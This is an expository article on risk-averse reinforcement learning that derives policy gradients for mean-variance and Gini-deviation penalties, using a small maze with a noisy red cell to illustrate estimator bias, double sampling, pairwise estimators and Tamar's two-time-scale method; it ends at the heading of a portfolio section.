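# Risk-averse policy gradients: penalising the variance or the Gini deviation of returns in reinforcement learning

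## Policy gradients and the spread of returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that gives it numerical rewards. In the standard form, the agent learns to maximise its average total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning also aims to keep the total from varying much, or from turning out very badly, from one run to the next. One family of methods subtracts a penalty for variation from the average total reward, then adjusts the agent in small steps to increase the result. The usual penalty is the variance of the total reward. A more recent alternative is the Gini deviation, a measure of spread that goes back to the statistician Corrado Gini.

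### States, actions and returns

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment produces a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its adjustable parameters $\theta$ can be the weights of a neural network or, in a small problem, one number for each pair of state and action.

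A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run from start to end. Its return is the sum of its rewards,

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. Chance enters through the policy, the movements of the environment and sometimes the rewards themselves, so the return is a random variable. Write $G$ for that random variable, $R_i$ for the return of the $i$-th sampled trajectory, and $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[G]$ for the mean. Risk-neutral learning maximises $J$ and ignores everything else about $G$.

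The average return does not show how widely returns vary. Suppose two portfolios both gain 5 per cent a year on average, but one gains between 4 and 6 per cent every year while the other gains 40 or loses 30 with equal chance. An investor who needs the money next year will not consider them equivalent. The same problem arises in the driving simulation that Mead, Costen and colleagues used in *Return Capping* (2025). Crossing a stretch of street takes 4, 5 or 11 units of time, and a stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in both cases. Both average 6.4, so a risk-neutral planner has no reason to prefer either, although the highway takes 18 units 30 per cent of the time and the street never takes more than 11. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) mentions a traffic controller who wants 99 per cent certainty that a delay will stay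 under an hour, which the average delay alone cannot establish.

### The guarded maze

The running example is a small maze. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the original, in which the short route to the goal crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in a fifth of all runs and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) modified the maze into the version used here.

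The modified maze is a 6-by-6 grid with walls. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, moves up, down, left or right, and has at most 100 moves to find the goal. Every move before the goal pays −1, and reaching the goal pays a fixed amount, 20 in one experiment and 40 in another. The exception is a single red cell. Entering it pays −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which averages

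$$0.4\times(-15)+0.2\times(-1)+0.4\times 13=-1 .$$

So the red cell costs, on average, exactly what any other cell costs. It adds noise and nothing else.

The short path crosses the red cell and takes 9 moves, by the count of Mead and colleagues; the long path avoids it and takes 11. Without discounting, the possible returns are these:

| Path | Reward in the red cell | Probability | Return, goal pays 20 | Return, goal pays 40 |
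|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −15 | 0.4 | −2 | 18 |
| Short | −1 | 0.2 | 12 | 32 |
| Short | 13 | 0.4 | 26 | 46 |
| Long | none | 1 | 10 | 30 |

With a goal reward of 20, the short path returns 12 on average and the long path always returns 10. (The experiments use $\gamma=0.999$, which lowers both averages by about 0.15.) A risk-neutral agent should therefore take the short path, while a sufficiently risk-averse one should take the long path.

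Luo and colleagues also made the layout more symmetric. The original had two openings towards the upper route and one towards the lower, and its upper routes tended to be longer. An agent might favour short routes or wide openings because of how it explores, and an observer could mistake this for an attitude to risk. With that source of confusion removed, an observer can easily judge risk aversion by whether the agent went round the red cell.

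Researchers still use variants of the maze. Mead and colleagues moved the goal so that the two routes take 6 and 14 moves, which makes a learner more likely to settle on the short route and never discover the long one. In *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), the guard cell gives one of five rewards between −60 and 60.

### The score-function gradient

A policy-gradient method improves $\theta$ by moving it a little in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the mean return that direction takes only a few lines to derive; Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, give the steps in this form. The mean is a sum over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability $P(\tau;\theta)$. A change in $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the return of any given trajectory. Since $\nabla_\theta P = P\,\nabla_\theta\log P$,

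$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P(\tau;\theta)=\sum_\tau P(\tau;\theta)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\omega(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\omega(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau;\theta)$ is the score of the trajectory, which gives the direction to move $\theta$ to make that trajectory more likely. A trajectory with a high return therefore moves $\theta$ further along its score than a trajectory with a low return does.

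The score is easy to compute. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each thing that happens next. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $\theta$ appears only in the policy's terms:

$$\omega(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The agent needs no model of its environment. It runs the policy $n$ times, multiplies each return by the score of its trajectory, and averages the products.

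The mean of the score is zero, because the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega(\tau)]=\sum_\tau P(\tau;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau;\theta)=\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau P(\tau;\theta)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

Subtracting a constant $c$, called a baseline, from every return therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged: $\mathbb{E}[(R-c)\,\omega]=\mathbb{E}[R\,\omega]-c\cdot 0$. It changes only the noise in the gradient estimate.

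*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) uses a maze of this design and relies on the fact that an agent already on the long path can mostly act as a risk-neutral agent would. The choice that matters comes at the start, so a simpler version of the problem keeps only that choice. The agent takes the short path with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and the long path otherwise. The score is $1-p$ for the short path and $-p$ for the long one, and its mean is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$, as required. With a goal reward of 20, the mean return is $12p+10(1-p)$, whose derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $2p(1-p)$. At $p=\tfrac12$ the derivative is 0.5, which weakly favours the short path.

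The same number can be estimated from single trajectories. The return times the score is −1, 6 or 13 on the short path, depending on the red cell, and −5 on the long one. These values average 0.5, with a variance of about 50. Subtracting a baseline of 11, the mean return of this policy, from each return changes the four values to −6.5, 0.5, 7.5 and 0.5. They still average 0.5, but the variance of the gradient estimate (not of the return) falls to about 20. No other constant baseline gives a lower variance here, because the remaining variance comes almost entirely from the randomness of the red cell.

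A baseline may also depend on the state, because the score of a single action has mean zero given the state. It must not depend on the action the agent then takes.

REINFORCE with a baseline combines this with one more economy. An action cannot influence rewards that came before it, so the products of earlier rewards with later scores average to zero and can go. Each action's score then multiplies only the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on, the reward-to-go $g_{i,t}$, less a learned estimate $v(s)$ of what the policy usually collects from that state:

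$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(g_{i,t}-v(s_{i,t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

After each update, the method fits $v$ to the observed rewards-to-go by least squares. The basic version then discards the batch, because its trajectories came from the policy before the update.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes several update steps on one batch and limits how far the policy can profitably drift while doing so. For each recorded action it computes the ratio $u=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ of the action's probability under the current policy to that under the policy that collected the data. It also estimates the advantage $A$, the amount by which the action did better than the policy's average in that state. It then maximises the mean of

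$$\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $u$ between the two bounds and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a good action the expression stops growing once $u$ passes $1+\epsilon$; for a bad one it stops growing once $u$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. Beyond those points that action contributes no further push. Luo and colleagues build on REINFORCE in the maze and on PPO for two simulated robots, a kind of task on which the plain policy gradient does poorly.

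### Mean return minus a penalty on spread

The risk-averse methods keep this machinery and change the objective. Luo and colleagues write it in a general form that covers nine different penalties:

$$\max_\theta\ \ J(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Spread}[G].$$

The objective subtracts $\lambda$ times the spread from the mean return, so $\lambda=0$ gives back the risk-neutral problem. In the maze with a goal reward of 20, the long path has no spread, and its objective is 10 for any $\lambda$. The objective for the short path is 12 minus $\lambda$ times its spread. The long path is therefore better once $\lambda$ exceeds 2 divided by the spread of the short path. This threshold depends on how spread is measured, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one measure may be useless for another.

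Some authors instead maximise the mean subject to a limit on risk. Prashanth and Fu use this constrained form, partly because a limit is often more intuitive than an abstract risk parameter. In traffic control, for example, the limit is the largest variability of delay that people will accept. The constrained and penalised forms are closely related, since the standard way to handle such a limit is to move it into the objective with a multiplier, which then serves as $\lambda$.

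Policy gradients suit these objectives better than dynamic programming, the classical approach to an MDP. Dynamic programming builds a good policy from the best continuation at each state. It relies on monotonicity, the property that a better continuation gives a better policy overall, which most risk criteria lack. Policy gradients require only an estimate of how the penalty changes with $\theta$, and the scores of the sampled trajectories provide most of the information for this estimate.

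Measures of spread are only one way to describe risk. Their defining property is that a constant added to every return changes nothing, and that a return which never varies has spread zero. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 adds 20 to every entry in the table of returns, and the spread of the short path stays exactly as it was. Tail measures record how bad the bad outcomes are, so they move with the constant. The best-known of them in reinforcement learning is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define it as

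$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G]=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_\beta\,d\beta ,$$

where $q_\beta$ is the $\beta$-quantile, the level below which a fraction $\beta$ of the returns fall. At $\alpha=0.2$ the short path has a CVaR of −2 when the goal pays 20 and of 18 when it pays 40.

The choice between a spread penalty and CVaR affects behaviour, and the spread penalty is not always better. Suppose the red cell's best reward were 113 instead of 13. The short path would then average 52 and its CVaR would still be −2, but its spread would be far larger, so the penalty would grow only because a better reward was possible. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalised objective wrongly ranks a certain 10 above a coin toss between 10 and 110, although the toss never returns less. Maximising CVaR avoids this error, because CVaR never falls when every outcome stays the same or improves.

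CVaR's weakness is that its standard policy gradient learns from only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of each batch. Mead and colleagues point out that at $\alpha=0.05$ it discards 95 per cent of the trajectories. In the maze, the discarded trajectories may include every run in which the agent found the long way round.

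## The mean-variance objective and its gradient

Variance, unlike CVaR, depends on every return in the batch. Write

$$V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(G-J)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[G^2]-J^2$$

for the variance of the return across trajectories. With a limit $\xi$ on the variance, or a price $\lambda$ on it, the constrained and penalised problems are

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta)\ \text{ subject to }\ V(\theta)\le\xi\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\theta\ J(\theta)-\lambda V(\theta).$$

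Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, list some closely related objectives, including the Sharpe ratio $J/\sqrt V$, a common measure in finance. They prefer variance to exponential utility, an older way of expressing risk aversion, because people seem to understand variance well but have little intuition for the exponent in the utility function.

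In the maze, all the variance of the short path comes from the red cell, whose reward has mean −1:

$$0.4\times 14^2+0.2\times 0^2+0.4\times 14^2=156.8 .$$

The long path therefore becomes better when $\lambda$ exceeds $d/156.8$, where $d$ is how much the detour lowers the mean return. For $d=2$, this threshold is about 0.0128.

Limiting the variance and penalising it can lead to different policies. If the agent takes the short path with probability $p$, its mean return is $10+2p$ and its variance is $160.8p-4p^2$. This is slightly more than $156.8p$ for $p$ between 0 and 1 because the random choice of path adds variance. Under a variance limit of 80, the best policy has $p\approx 0.504$. No value of $\lambda$ produces that policy, because the two pure paths tie at the threshold, where every mixture scores worse, and one of the pure paths scores best at any other value. Mannor and Tsitsiklis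 (2011) make the more general point in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that the set of achievable pairs of mean and variance need not be convex, and that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one under a variance limit.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Measuring the variance of a fixed policy is fairly easy. Let $J(s)$ and $M(s)$ be the mean and the mean square of the return from state $s$ onwards. Then, with $s'$ for the next state,

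$$J(s)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma J(s')],\qquad M(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r^2+2\gamma\,r\,J(s')+\gamma^2M(s')\big],$$

and the variance is $M(s)-J(s)^2$. Matthew Sobel derived equations of this kind, known as Bellman equations, in 1982. Both are linear in the unknowns, which let Tamar and colleagues learn $J$ and $M$ together from sampled runs. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a number of observed transitions that suffices to estimate both the mean and the variance to a chosen accuracy. One practical nuisance is that subtracting one approximate quantity from another can give a negative variance. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) avoids the subtraction by learning the variance itself.

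Improving the policy is harder. The variance has a Bellman equation of its own,

$$V(s)=\mathrm{Var}\big[r+\gamma J(s')\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

but its first term contains the means of the continuations. A continuation with a higher mean and no more variance can therefore raise the variance of the whole. This is the missing monotonicity that rules out dynamic programming.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis illustrate this failure with an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 1. If only the second step counted, the certain 1 would be better. But always taking it gives a total of 1 or 2, with variance 0.25, while taking it only after a first reward of 0 gives a total of 1 every time, with no variance. The penalised objective is $1.5-0.25\lambda$ for the first policy and 1 for the second, so when $\lambda>2$ the best policy turns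 down the second reward if the first was 1. This policy has to remember the first reward, which an ordinary policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ does not do unless the state includes it.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of its description. Their proof encodes, as an MDP, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the MDP, half of all runs end at once with a total of 0. The other half pass through $n$ states, and in the $i$-th the agent chooses between $+r_i$ and $-r_i$. The return has zero variance only if these runs also total 0, and the agent can arrange that only if the numbers split evenly. So any algorithm that can tell whether a zero-variance policy exists also solves the splitting problem.

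Their theorem concerns limits on mean and variance, but the same construction also works for the penalised form. With $\lambda=3$, the best objective is 0 if the numbers split evenly. If they do not, every run that passes through the $n$ states ends with a total whose absolute value is at least 1, and the objective is at most −¼.

The result covers problems with a finite horizon, and it holds even when the agent knows all the probabilities. (Prashanth and Fu cite it as a result about discounted problems, which is not quite accurate.) The problem stays hard when policies can randomise or use memory. For policies that see only the current state and the time, it is hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. For agents that also track their total reward so far, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance. With whole-number rewards, the running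 time grows polynomially with the size of the largest reward, so small, fully known problems with moderate rewards are manageable. These algorithms don't help when the learner has only sampled runs or the set of states is very large.

### An exact formula in linear-quadratic control

An exact expression for the variance does not make the optimisation easy, as a recent result from control theory shows. In linear-quadratic control the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus a random disturbance, and the cost of each step is quadratic. A linear controller sets the input to $Kx$, where $x$ is the state and $K$ a matrix. Teng, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR*, derived the variance of the discounted total cost for such a controller. With Gaussian disturbances of covariance $\Sigma$ it is

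$$V=\frac{2\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma P\Sigma)+4\gamma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma PZ).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix $P$ gives the expected cost from each state, and $Z$ adds up, with discounting, the size of the states towards which the controller is steering the system when each disturbance arrives. The first term is the variation from the disturbances alone. The second comes from their interaction with the system's state, since a disturbance adds more to the cost when the system is already off course.

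Even with this formula, minimising the mean cost plus $\lambda V$ is still a non-convex problem. Gradient descent reaches the global optimum of the risk-neutral version, but that guarantee relies on properties that fail here. Teng and colleagues add a barrier term that keeps the controller stable, and prove that their gradient descent approaches a stationary point of the resulting objective, which may not be the best controller. In a vehicle-steering example, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 cut the variance from about 630 to about 220 and raised the mean cost from 143 to roughly 185. Increases beyond $\lambda=2$ brought little benefit. Large values of $\lambda$ made big sideways deviations rarer, but the risk of a large heading error was lowest at moderate values.

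Policy-gradient methods accept the same limitation: they climb from wherever they start. The maze shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a half-trained agent reaches the goal by the long path with probability $q$, for a return of 10, and otherwise uses up its 100 moves, for a return of −100. The mean is $-100+110q$ and the variance is $110^2q(1-q)$, so the slope of the penalised objective in $q$ is

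$$110-12{,}100\,\lambda\,(1-2q).$$

When $q$ is near 0, this is negative for any $\lambda$ above about 0.009. The agent needs $\lambda$ above 0.0128 to prefer the long path to the short one, so every $\lambda$ large enough for that also pushes an agent that rarely finds the goal towards never finding it, because never finding it has no variance. Luo and colleagues ran MVO, the plain mean-variance policy gradient, with $\lambda=1$, where this push lasts until $q$ is almost one half. Real returns take many values between these two, and MVO did learn the maze with a goal reward of 20, so the two-outcome model overstates the danger. Even so, a large $\lambda$ can discourage the agent from reaching the goal as well as from entering the red cell.

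### The gradient of the variance

The variance gradient needs no new machinery. The return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$, and neither does its square, so the argument that gave $\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[R\,\omega]$ also gives $\nabla\mathbb{E}[G^2]=\mathbb{E}[R^2\omega]$. Differentiating $V=\mathbb{E}[G^2]-J^2$ then gives

$$\nabla V=\nabla\mathbb{E}[G^2]-2J\,\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[R^2\omega]-2J\,\mathbb{E}[R\,\omega].$$

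Because the score has mean zero, adding $J^2\,\mathbb{E}[\omega]$ changes nothing, and the expression collapses to

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-J)^2\,\omega\big].$$

A step that lowers the variance therefore most strongly discourages the trajectories whose returns are furthest from the mean, whether above or below it. A return of 26 counts against the short path just as a return of −2 does.

In the two-path maze with $p=\tfrac12$ and a goal reward of 20, $\nabla\mathbb{E}[G^2]=50.2$, $J=11$ and $\nabla J=0.5$, so $\nabla V=50.2-2(11)(0.5)=39.2$. The gradient of the penalised objective is therefore $0.5-39.2\lambda$, which lowers the probability of the short path once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.0128, the same threshold as before.

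### Double sampling

The term $J\,\nabla J$ causes trouble when the agent has only samples. It is a product of two expectations, and the obvious estimate multiplies the average return of a batch by the average of $R\,\omega$ over the same batch. Of the $n^2$ products this creates, $n$ pair a trajectory with itself. Those have expectation $\mathbb{E}[R^2\omega]$ instead of $J\,\nabla J$, so the estimate averages

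$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)J\,\nabla J+\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}[R^2\omega].$$

With a single trajectory, the estimate of $\nabla V$ is badly wrong. It becomes $R^2\omega-2R\cdot R\,\omega=-R^2\omega$, the squared-return term with its sign reversed. With 50 trajectories, the batch size Luo and colleagues used in the maze, the estimate averages 37.4 instead of 39.2.

The standard solution is double sampling, which estimates $J$ from one set of trajectories and $\nabla J$ from another, independent set. Because the two estimates are independent, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations, so the bias disappears. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularizaton* (2022) traces the difficulty to work by Baird in 1995 and says it makes the variance term impractical. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment* (2020)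 also treats it as a serious obstacle.

Luo and colleagues dispute an earlier claim that double sampling requires a simulator able to draw two next states from the same state. They seem to be right for agents that can be restarted, because two complete trajectories from the start are enough. Their MVO splits its batch, using $n/2$ trajectories for $J$ and the other $n/2$ for $\nabla J$, so each factor is estimated from half the data. Needing two trajectories is a more serious obstacle for methods that update after every trajectory, such as Tamar's method and MVP, and each has its own way around it.

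### Changing the scale and adding a constant

Critics of variance penalties often say that they are sensitive to the size of the rewards. Two separate problems go under that description.

The first concerns scale. Multiply every reward by $c$, and the mean is multiplied by $c$ but the variance by $c^2$. The objective becomes

$$cJ-\lambda c^2V=c\,\big(J-(c\lambda)V\big),$$

so the agent behaves as though $\lambda$ were $c$ times larger. In the maze with rewards ten times as large, the detour costs 20 and the red cell's variance is 15,680. The threshold drops from 0.0128 to 0.00128. At $\lambda=0.005$ the best path is the short one before the change and the long one after it, although the only difference is the unit of account.

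This problem belongs to variance itself, and no estimator can remove it. Luo and colleagues rightly warn against shrinking the rewards to calm an unstable gradient, since that changes which policy is best. A designer who knows $c$ can divide $\lambda$ by $c$ and recover the original problem exactly. The difficulty is in practice: $\lambda$ has to be tuned afresh for each task, because it carries the units of one over reward. (For the Gini deviation the threshold in the maze would not move at all.)

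The second problem concerns a constant added to every return. This leaves the variance, its gradient and the best policy exactly as they were, yet it can swamp the estimate of the gradient with noise. The reason shows when the weight on each trajectory's score is rewritten:

$$R^2-2JR=(R-J)^2-J^2 .$$

The final $J^2$ multiplies the score, so it contributes nothing on average, but it adds noise that grows with the square of the mean return. In the two-path maze at $p=\tfrac12$, raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 lifts $J^2$ from 121 to 961. The standard deviation of a single trajectory's contribution rises from 36 to 442, while the true gradient stays at 39.2. With the larger reward, averaging over 50 trajectories still leaves an error of about 62, even if the agent knows $J$ exactly.

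Luo and colleagues do not separate the problems of using variance as a penalty from the problems of how MVO estimates the gradient. They say that the squared-return term makes the gradient "sensitive to the numerical scale of the return", and they test this by raising the goal reward from 20 to 40, after which MVO does worse. This change adds 20 to the return of runs that reach the goal and leaves other runs unchanged, so it does not simply rescale the returns. The gap between success and failure widens from 110 to 130, which increases the variance of a half-trained agent's returns. The experiment therefore shows that MVO as implemented is fragile, but not how much each problem contributes.

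### A gradient from pairs of trajectories

The noise from an added constant is avoidable, and so is the split batch. Both disappear if the derivation starts from a different expression for the variance, which Luo and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of nine penalties, credit to Gini: half the expected squared difference between two independent returns,

$$V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-R_2)^2\big].$$

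The probability of drawing a particular pair of trajectories is the product of their two probabilities, so the score of the pair is $\omega_1+\omega_2$. Differentiating gives $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(R_1-R_2)^2(\omega_1+\omega_2)]$. The two trajectories play identical roles, so the two halves are equal and

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-R_2)^2\,\omega_1\big].$$

Multiplying out the square confirms it. The three terms are $\mathbb{E}[R_1^2\omega_1]$, then $-2\,\mathbb{E}[R_2]\,\mathbb{E}[R_1\omega_1]=-2J\,\nabla J$, and finally $\mathbb{E}[R_2^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\omega_1]=0$.

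Any two different trajectories in a batch are independent, so a single batch supplies $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, and their average is unbiased:

$$\widehat{\nabla V}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\ne i}(R_i-R_j)^2\,\omega_i .$$

Double sampling was needed only to avoid pairing a trajectory with itself, which the double sum never does. A constant added to every return cancels inside each difference. The double sum also takes little computation, because its inner sum equals $n\big[(R_i-\bar R)^2+s^2\big]$, where $\bar R$ is the mean return of the batch and $s^2$ is the average squared distance from that mean.

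A batch of four trajectories shows the contrast with MVO. Suppose three took the short path, with returns −2, 12 and 26, and one took the long path, with return 10. At $p=\tfrac12$ their scores are ½, ½, ½ and −½. The average squared differences between each return and the other three are 374.7, 132, 412 and 134.7. Multiplying each by its score and averaging gives 98. This is far from 39.2, as expected with only four trajectories, but it stays at 98 when the goal reward rises from 20 to 40. Suppose MVO takes $J$ from the first two trajectories, $\nabla J$ from the last two and the squared-return term from all four. Its estimate for the same four runs rises from 50.5 to 120.5 with that change in goal reward.

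Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) uses one to estimate a different product of expectations from a single batch, and credits Zhou and colleagues with writing another policy gradient as an average over pairs. Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate the gradient of the Gini deviation by comparing each trajectory with all the others, but they prescribe two separate sets of trajectories for the variance, although the same comparison would also have worked there.

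The weights in the pairwise estimate are all positive and therefore far from centred, so subtracting a baseline improves the estimate, as it does for the mean. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) remarks that a constant offset in the reward is often a dominant source of noise in the ordinary policy gradient. In the variance gradient, the remaining offset is the typical squared difference between two returns. For trajectory $i$, the average squared difference between the other trajectories' returns estimates this offset. That average does not depend on $\omega_i$, so subtracting it from the weight introduces no bias, though the method then needs at least three trajectories. With this baseline, a trajectory becomes less likely if its return is further from the others than they are from one another, and more likely if it is closer.

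The standard deviations below are per trajectory, for large batches in the two-path maze at $p=\tfrac12$. Dividing them by $\sqrt n$ gives the error for a batch of $n$ trajectories.

| Weight on each trajectory's score | Goal pays 20 | Goal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2-2JR$, with $J$ known | 36 | 442 |
| Average squared difference from the other returns | 83 | 83 |
| The same, minus the average squared difference among the others | 28 | 28 |

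With a goal reward of 20, the usual formula is less noisy than the plain pairwise one because $J^2=121$ is fairly near the best constant to subtract, which is about 79. This is a coincidence that does not hold when the goal reward changes. The version with the baseline is the least noisy in both columns.

Using pairs of returns does not solve the problem of scale, because $(R_1-R_2)^2$ still grows with the square of the rewards and one extreme return can still dominate a batch. It also requires two returns from the same policy. An agent that updates its policy after every trajectory has only one, so it must carry over an estimate of the mean from earlier trajectories.

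## Tamar's method and MVP

Tamar's method and MVP both update the policy after every trajectory. Both use earlier trajectories to estimate the factor $J$ in the product $J\,\nabla J$, which appears in the variance gradient. The justifications for this are quite different, but the two update rules are nearly identical.

### The variance of an episode

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, worked on episodic tasks, in which every trajectory eventually reaches a state that ends it. Let $P'(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the agent moves from state $x$ to state $y$ without ending the episode. For rewards that depend only on the state, the variance of the undiscounted return from $x$ onwards is

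$$V(x)=\rho(x)+\sum_y P'(y\mid x)\,V(y),\qquad \rho(x)=\sum_y P'(y\mid x)J(y)^2-\Big(\sum_y P'(y\mid x)J(y)\Big)^2 .$$

The term $\rho(x)$ is the variance that the next move adds, because some next states have better prospects than others. In matrix form the solution is $V=(I-P')^{-1}\rho$. The entries of the inverse are expected numbers of visits, so the variance of the return is the sum of $\rho$ over all states, weighted by the expected number of visits to each. The inverse exists because every episode ends, whereas Sobel's equations for discounted returns relied on $\gamma<1$.

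The formula applies to the two-path maze if each of the red cell's three rewards counts as a separate state. The choice of path then contributes $4p(1-p)$, and the red cell contributes $156.8$ whenever the agent enters it. At $p=\tfrac12$ the total is $1+78.4=79.4$.

If the problem is small and fully known, differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution is the exact gradient of $V$. Otherwise the agent has to estimate the gradient from sampled trajectories.

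### The penalty on excess variance

Tamar and colleagues want the highest mean return whose variance stays below a limit $\xi$. They turn this into an unconstrained problem by penalising the squared excess:

$$\max_\theta\ J-\kappa\,\max(0,\,V-\xi)^2 .$$

We write this coefficient as $\kappa$ to distinguish it from $\lambda$, the weight on variance in $J-\lambda V$. The gradient of the new objective is $\nabla J-2\kappa\max(0,V-\xi)\,\nabla V$, so the method behaves as if $\lambda$ were $2\kappa(V-\xi)$ above the limit and zero below it. A policy that already satisfies the limit therefore gets the risk-neutral update, $\nabla J$.

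This penalty can find policies that no fixed $\lambda$ can, such as the best policy in the two-path maze under a variance limit of 80, which has $p\approx0.504$. With $\kappa=0.01$, the squared penalty has a single maximum at $p\approx0.508$, where the variance is about 80.6. At that point, the penalty's slope with respect to variance is 0.0128, the value of $\lambda$ at which the two paths tie. The variance settles slightly above the limit because the penalty is zero at the limit. With $\kappa=0.001$, it settles at about 86.4. Tamar and colleagues suggest solving the problem for one value of $\kappa$, then increasing $\kappa$ and starting again from the previous solution.

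### Two fast averages and a slow policy

After the $k$-th trajectory, with return $R_k$ and score $\omega_k$, the sampled version of the method makes three updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat J&\leftarrow \hat J+\alpha_k\,(R_k-\hat J),\\
\hat V&\leftarrow \hat V+\alpha_k\,(R_k^2-\hat J^2-\hat V),\\
\theta&\leftarrow \theta+\beta_k\Big[R_k-2\kappa\max(0,\hat V-\xi)\,\big(R_k^2-2\hat J R_k\big)\Big]\omega_k .
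\end{aligned}$$

All three right-hand sides use the values of $\hat J$ and $\hat V$ from before the trajectory. The first two lines update running averages with step size $\alpha_k$, and the third updates the policy with step size $\beta_k$.

Since $\hat J$ comes only from earlier trajectories, the newest one never multiplies itself, and the bias that made double sampling necessary does not arise. Another error takes its place. The earlier trajectories came from earlier policies, so $\hat J$ lags behind the current mean. Suppose the mean return is rising by 0.1 per trajectory and $\alpha=0.05$. The running average then trails by about $0.1/0.05=2$, and the estimated variance gradient averages

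$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[G^2]-2\hat J\,\nabla J=\nabla V+2(J-\hat J)\,\nabla J=\nabla V+4\,\nabla J .$$

At an effective penalty weight of 0.1, the extra term cancels 40 per cent of the push towards a higher mean. The lag is proportional to the speed of the policy divided by the speed of the average, so it disappears if $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ tends to zero. This arrangement is called two-time-scale stochastic approximation. The averages update on the fast scale, where the policy is almost stationary, so they are almost exact by the time the policy moves on the slow scale, and the policy follows the true gradient.

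Tamar and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty coefficient, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective. The step sizes must satisfy $\beta_k/\alpha_k\to0$, and each sequence must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k=1/k$. The remaining conditions are that every policy keeps returning to the state that ends an episode, that means and variances are bounded, and that the objective has bounded second derivatives and a countable set of local optima.

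The theorem gives no convergence rate. With the step sizes above, the ratio is 0.063 after 1,000 trajectories and 0.01 after 100,000. By then, each trajectory moves the policy by one hundred-thousandth of an estimated gradient. Faster learning requires accepting more lag, and the theorem does not establish how much lag is safe.

### The portfolio experiment

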